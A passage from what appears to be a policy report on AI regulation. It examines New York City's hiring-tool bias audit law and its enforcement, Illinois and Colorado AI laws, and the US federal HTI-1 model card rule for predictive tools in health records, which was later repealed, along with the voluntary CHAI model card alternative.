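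Some audits had little connection with real hiring. An employer without enough past data can use test data, and 16 per cent of the reports did so. The city sets no requirements for how to create test data. At least one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores will usually produce similar results for every group, even if the tool is biased.

In 86 per cent of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues also couldn't find the date on which the employer began using the tool, although the law requires employers to publish it. Employers also replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, which made it hard to follow a tool over time. The researchers recommend that employers submit audits to the enforcing agency in a standard format, and that the agency keep them all on one public website.

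### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, reported on how DCWP had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) says the Comptroller found the enforcement system ineffective.

DCWP relied on complaints, which applicants can make through 311, the city's information line. When state auditors made test calls about hiring software, 75 per cent were misrouted and never reached DCWP. The department received two complaints in two years, according to a technology vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*.

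Better call handling would solve only part of the problem, because DCWP asks people in its FAQ to include the tool's name and type when they complain, and an applicant whose employer has posted nothing is unlikely to know either.

DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies itself and identified one case of non-compliance. State auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These were not proven breaches, but a few borderline cases could not explain such a large difference. DCWP staff had not followed the department's own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

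DCWP accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DLA Piper. It promised to direct complaints to the right staff, train them, write down its procedures, interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. Demonstrations could be the most useful change, since they might show how much an employer relies on a score. However, Wright and colleagues note that the law gives DCWP no power to investigate proactively, so the agency may depend on employers' cooperation.

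### Enforcement and new laws in 2026

DCWP has become tougher overall. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that its new commissioner, Sam Levine, has brought the approach he developed at the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, and the department has more money and staff. By early December, though, DCWP did not appear to have announced any penalty under Local Law 144.

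The New York City Council doesn't seem to have amended the law either, but its *Local Law 25* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees.

The council could set a minimum impact ratio, as Wright and colleagues suggest, though any figure would be arbitrary. A minimum would stop an employer from publishing a ratio of 0.3 and continuing to use the tool. But it could give employers more reason to claim that their tools aren't covered, so the council would need to make the definition of a covered tool harder to evade at the same time.

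Since 1 January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice that they use it, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). The Act sets no numerical test for discrimination, so a court or agency can consider the whole case, but only after an applicant brings one.

### Colorado's replacement law

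Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have gone much further than New York's law by requiring organisations to complete impact assessments for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring, lending, housing and health care. Legislators postponed the Act, then repealed and replaced it on 14 May 2026 before it took effect, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026).

The new law, the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes it as narrower than the old one. *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the law shifts attention from the technology to its results.

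Colorado faces the same question of scope as New York. The attorney general's draft rules of October 2026 include a presumption about when a tool materially influences a decision, which could make it harder for a company to exempt itself. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, wants a narrower presumption and at least twelve months to comply after the final rules come out, according to Crenshaw (2026), *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*.

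The attorney general has offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Even that may be delayed, because Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was on hold after xAI sued in April over the earlier law.

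## US disclosure rules for predictive tools in health records

New York's bias audit law applies to employers that use hiring software. In health care, a federal rule known as HTI-1 instead bound the companies that develop electronic health record software, but not the hospitals and doctors that use it. From January 2025, these developers had to give users information about each predictive tool they supplied, such as one that warns that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In October 2026, the government issued a rule that repeals this requirement from 28 December, less than two years after it took effect.

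### How certification gave the rule force

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services, runs a certification programme for health record software. Participation is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software for some programmes under Medicare, the federal health insurance scheme for older people, so a developer without a certificate would struggle to sell to them. More than 96 per cent of hospitals and 78 per cent of office-based physicians use certified software, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

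HTI-1, published in January 2024, made disclosure a condition of certification. Developers had until 31 December 2024 to update their products, and from 1 January 2025 they had to keep the information current, according to a guide from ONC (2024). The rule covered tools that learn patterns from data, whatever their level of risk. These ranged from simple calculators that estimate a patient's chance of returning to hospital to language models that draft clinical notes. The rule didn't cover body mass index calculators, because their formula doesn't come from training data.

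Developers also had to manage each tool's risks in eight areas, including fairness, safety and privacy, and publish a summary of how they did so. They could choose how rigorous to be and how much detail to give.

A private certification body authorised by ONC reviewed the public summary, but the developer only had to attest that it met the rest of the requirement, and there was no test. A developer that broke the programme's rules could lose its certificate, a serious penalty, but ONC doesn't appear to have announced any action over missing information about a predictive tool.

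### What a doctor would see

HTI-1 listed 31 "source attributes", which are facts about how a tool works, how its developer built and tested it, and how people should use it. Many people call the resulting page a model card. The table shows an invented card for a record software company's own sepsis predictor.

| Group | Attributes | What the card might contain | How many the developer could mark "not available" |
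|---|---|---|---|
| Details and output | 4 | The developer's name, who funded the tool, and a score from 0 to 100 that predicts sepsis | None |
| Purpose | 4 | For adults on general wards; informs doctors and nurses but doesn't replace their judgement | None |
| Cautions | 2 | Not for children; more false alarms after surgery | None |
| Training data | 4 | Records from three city teaching hospitals; age and sex used as inputs; few patients from rural areas | None |
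| Fairness process | 2 | The developer compared error rates by sex and race, and retrained the model to narrow a gap | None |
| External validation | 4 | Not available | 4 |
| Measured performance | 5 | Accuracy and fairness in test data from the same three hospitals; nothing from elsewhere, and nothing on deaths prevented | 3 |
| Maintenance | 4 | The developer reviews accuracy and fairness every year; no results from this hospital | 2 |
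| Updates | 2 | Not available | 2 |

The developer could therefore leave out 11 of the 31 attributes, as long as the software indicated that they were missing. Nine of the 11 concern how well the tool works on data from other places, including the hospital using it, or whether it improves patients' health. A doctor in a small rural hospital could read a card that complied with HTI-1 and still not know whether the tool worked on patients like hers.

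Allowing gaps made sense because a developer can't report an outside test that nobody has done, and a hospital that sees "not available" at least knows to do its own test. But if someone tested the tool later, the developer had to add the results only if it knew about them, which gave it some reason not to ask its customers what they had found.

ONC set no minimum accuracy and didn't prescribe any measure of fairness, so two developers could report figures that a hospital couldn't compare.

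### Tools from other companies

If the hospital instead buys its sepsis predictor from a start-up and connects it to its record software, the record company doesn't have to provide any information about the predictor, even though the alert may appear on the same screen. The company only has to provide the 31 fields and let the hospital fill them in, so all of them could stay empty. ONC had proposed that the software should at least indicate when such information was missing, but dropped the idea, according to a statement quoted in Healthcare IT News' *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2*.

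If the record company included the start-up's predictor in its own certified product, however, the record company had to supply the attributes. ONC's certification guide, *Decision Support Interventions*, confirms that this requirement applied whoever had developed the tool. A doctor looking at an alert could not easily have told which arrangement was in place.

The doctor might also be unable to open the card. HTI-1 required developers to give access to "a limited set of identified users", and each hospital could decide who they were. A hospital might choose senior doctors and administrators but not the doctor on the night shift.

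### What is known about use

Nobody appears to have published figures on how fully developers completed their cards, and the programme didn't produce any because developers certified by attestation. The nearest evidence is an older paper, from 2022, in which Stanford researchers compared the documentation of 12 predictive models from Epic, the largest American supplier of hospital record software, with 15 published guidelines on what such documents should contain. The typical model's documentation covered only about 40 per cent of the recommended items. HTI-1 probably improved on this, since it made 20 attributes compulsory, but that is an inference from the rule.

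Evidence on whether clinicians read the cards is equally limited. The government later said clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients. *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a Nonalgorithmic blog post on the repeal, repeats this claim without figures. The claim is plausible because a doctor who gets a sepsis alert has to decide quickly and has little time to study training data. But some doctors may also have lacked access to the cards, and a hospital committee could have read the card carefully before anyone switched the tool on.

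More is known about whether hospitals test tools on their own patients. In the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey, about 65 per cent of hospitals said they used predictive models, and 79 per cent of those got models from their record software company. Of the hospitals using models, 61 per cent had checked a model's accuracy on their own data, but only 44 per cent had checked for bias. The hospitals reported this themselves and may have counted brief checks the same as thorough ones. The survey also predates the cards, so it can't show whether they affected testing.

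A study of Epic's own sepsis model shows why local tests matter. Researchers at the University of Michigan applied the model to 38,455 stays in their hospital in 2018 and 2019. Epic had reported that the model would score a random patient who develops sepsis higher than one who doesn't 76 to 83 per cent of the time. In Michigan the figure was 63 per cent, where chance would give 50 per cent. At the alert threshold the researchers used, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67 per cent, even though it raised alerts in 18 per cent of all stays.

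Epic objected that the researchers hadn't tuned the model to their hospital, as it expects customers to do, and later released a revised version. One hospital's results can't show how the model performed everywhere, and the study came out in 2021, before HTI-1. If the same thing happened under HTI-1, the card would have to include the developer's favourable figure from its own test data, but including the hospital's figure would be optional.

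### The repeal

On 29 December 2025, ONC published a proposed rule, HTI-5, to remove the model card requirements, according to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. Developers had been subject to the full requirements for less than a year. The proposal would have removed 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria and revised seven. Healthcare Dive reported that officials considered the affected criteria already well established in the market, duplicative, or too demanding for companies.

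The final rule came out on 26 October 2026. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that ONC had abandoned many of its planned cuts and removed only 14 criteria. But ONC went ahead with its planned cuts for predictive tools. According to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026), it removed the source attributes and the duties to manage each tool's risks and keep the information up to date. *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress from GAO, the federal audit office, gives the effective date as 28 December 2026.

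ONC justified its proposal by citing a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to the law firm Reed Smith's analysis, *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. In the final rule, ONC also cited the burden on developers, which it said discouraged investment. It argued that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and for a federal rule against discrimination in health care. More generally, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) predicts that lower barriers to certification will increase competition and give hospitals more choice.

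The $1.55 billion savings estimate covers all of HTI-5 and is the present value of annual savings that continue forever. Pennic reports annual savings of $108.1 million, and dividing this by the 7 per cent discount rate gives roughly $1.54 billion. The total doesn't show how much developers will save by dropping model cards, or what hospitals will spend to get the same information.

A large majority of commenters on the model cards opposed removing them, according to Nonalgorithmic. Some pointed out that the main readers had always been the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor tools, not doctors at the bedside. This is a strong reply to the argument about clinicians, because a card can protect thousands of patients even if only one committee reads it. The EHR Association (2026), the trade body for record software companies, said it was still evaluating the final rule but was pleased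 that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations. Its statement doesn't mention model cards.

It is also doubtful that the government can rely on other regulators. Many tools inside health records fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices. The discrimination rule requires hospitals that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find out whether their tools use characteristics such as race, sex or age, and to reduce any resulting risk of discrimination. HTI-1 required developers to disclose those inputs. After the repeal, hospitals still have this duty, but it is harder for them to get the information they need to meet it.

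Hospitals can still ask for the 31 attributes in their purchase contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. This may be easy for a large hospital group with its own lawyers and data scientists, but a small rural hospital has little bargaining power with a company like Epic and is less able to test a tool itself.

Disclosure by developers is limited because they can't compare a tool's outputs with human decisions in actual use before a hospital has used it. Figures from a different federal programme show what such a comparison can reveal. Medicare is running a pilot in six states in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Records obtained by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, show that officials sent compliance demands to four of the six suppliers in the first three months. In Texas, the AI approved 62 per cent of requests, and the figure rose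 to 84 per cent after human review. Reviewers therefore approved about 58 per cent of the requests that the AI hadn't. These tools assess claims rather than advise doctors, so the figures aren't evidence about sepsis predictors.

### The Coalition for Health AI's model card

The main voluntary alternative is a model card from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit association of hospitals, technology companies and other health organisations. CHAI released a draft in late 2024, designed partly to help developers meet HTI-1.

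| | HTI-1 | CHAI model card |
|---|---|---|
| Who fills it in | Record software companies, for the tools they supply | Any developer that chooses to |
| Tools from other companies | Fields provided, but nobody had to complete them | The tool's own developer can complete the card |
| Content | 31 attributes | Similar subjects, in a shorter format, with measures of usefulness, fairness and safety |
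| Who checks | A certification body, mostly relying on the developer's word | The buyer, if anyone |
| What follows a failure | Possible loss of certification | Possible loss of a sale |

CHAI's card could fill one of HTI-1's biggest gaps, because a start-up that develops a sepsis predictor, for example, knows far more about it than the health-record company does. The card's shorter, common format also makes it easier for hospitals to compare tools. But a developer with poor results can leave out unfavorable figures or not publish a card at all, and only customers put pressure on it to disclose them.

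There seems to be no public count of completed CHAI cards. CHAI has said that about 3,000 organisations have joined it, but members don't have to produce cards or ask their suppliers for them, so this figure gives little idea of how many organisations use the cards. The repeal of HTI-1 could increase demand for cards, since hospitals now need another way to ask for the same facts, but it also removes one of developers' main reasons to write those facts down.

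### What patients get

HTI-1 dealt with equal treatment more directly than with any other right. Developers had to disclose whether a tool used any of nine kinds of personal data, including race, ethnicity, language, sex, gender identity and social circumstances. They also had to describe how well the training data represented different groups, what they had done about bias, and how fair the tool was in their own tests. A hospital could use these disclosures to spot, for example, a sepsis predictor trained on very few Black patients. The hospital could still use that predictor, because HTI-1 didn't limit how unequal a tool's results could be.

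The disclosure rules had a weak point for language models that read only free text. Developers could state that the training data did not include variables such as race or language, even though doctors often mention these in their notes and a model can learn from them there as easily as from a separate field.

HTI-1 gave patients almost nothing. They could read the developer's public summary of its risk management if they knew which software their hospital used, but they had no right to see the card. Nobody had to tell a patient that a tool had scored her, give her the score or explain how it affected her treatment. She couldn't opt out, and if the tool missed her sepsis, the rule gave her no way to complain or seek compensation. She would have to rely on other laws, such as those on medical negligence, and might never learn that software was involved.

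CHAI's card has a field for whether the developer requires or suggests telling patients or getting their consent, but hospitals can ignore the answer. Some states require disclosure, including Texas, where health care providers have had to tell patients when they use AI in their treatment since the beginning of 2026. Patients in Texas may therefore learn that AI was used in their care just as their hospitals lose the federal guarantee of information about how that AI works.
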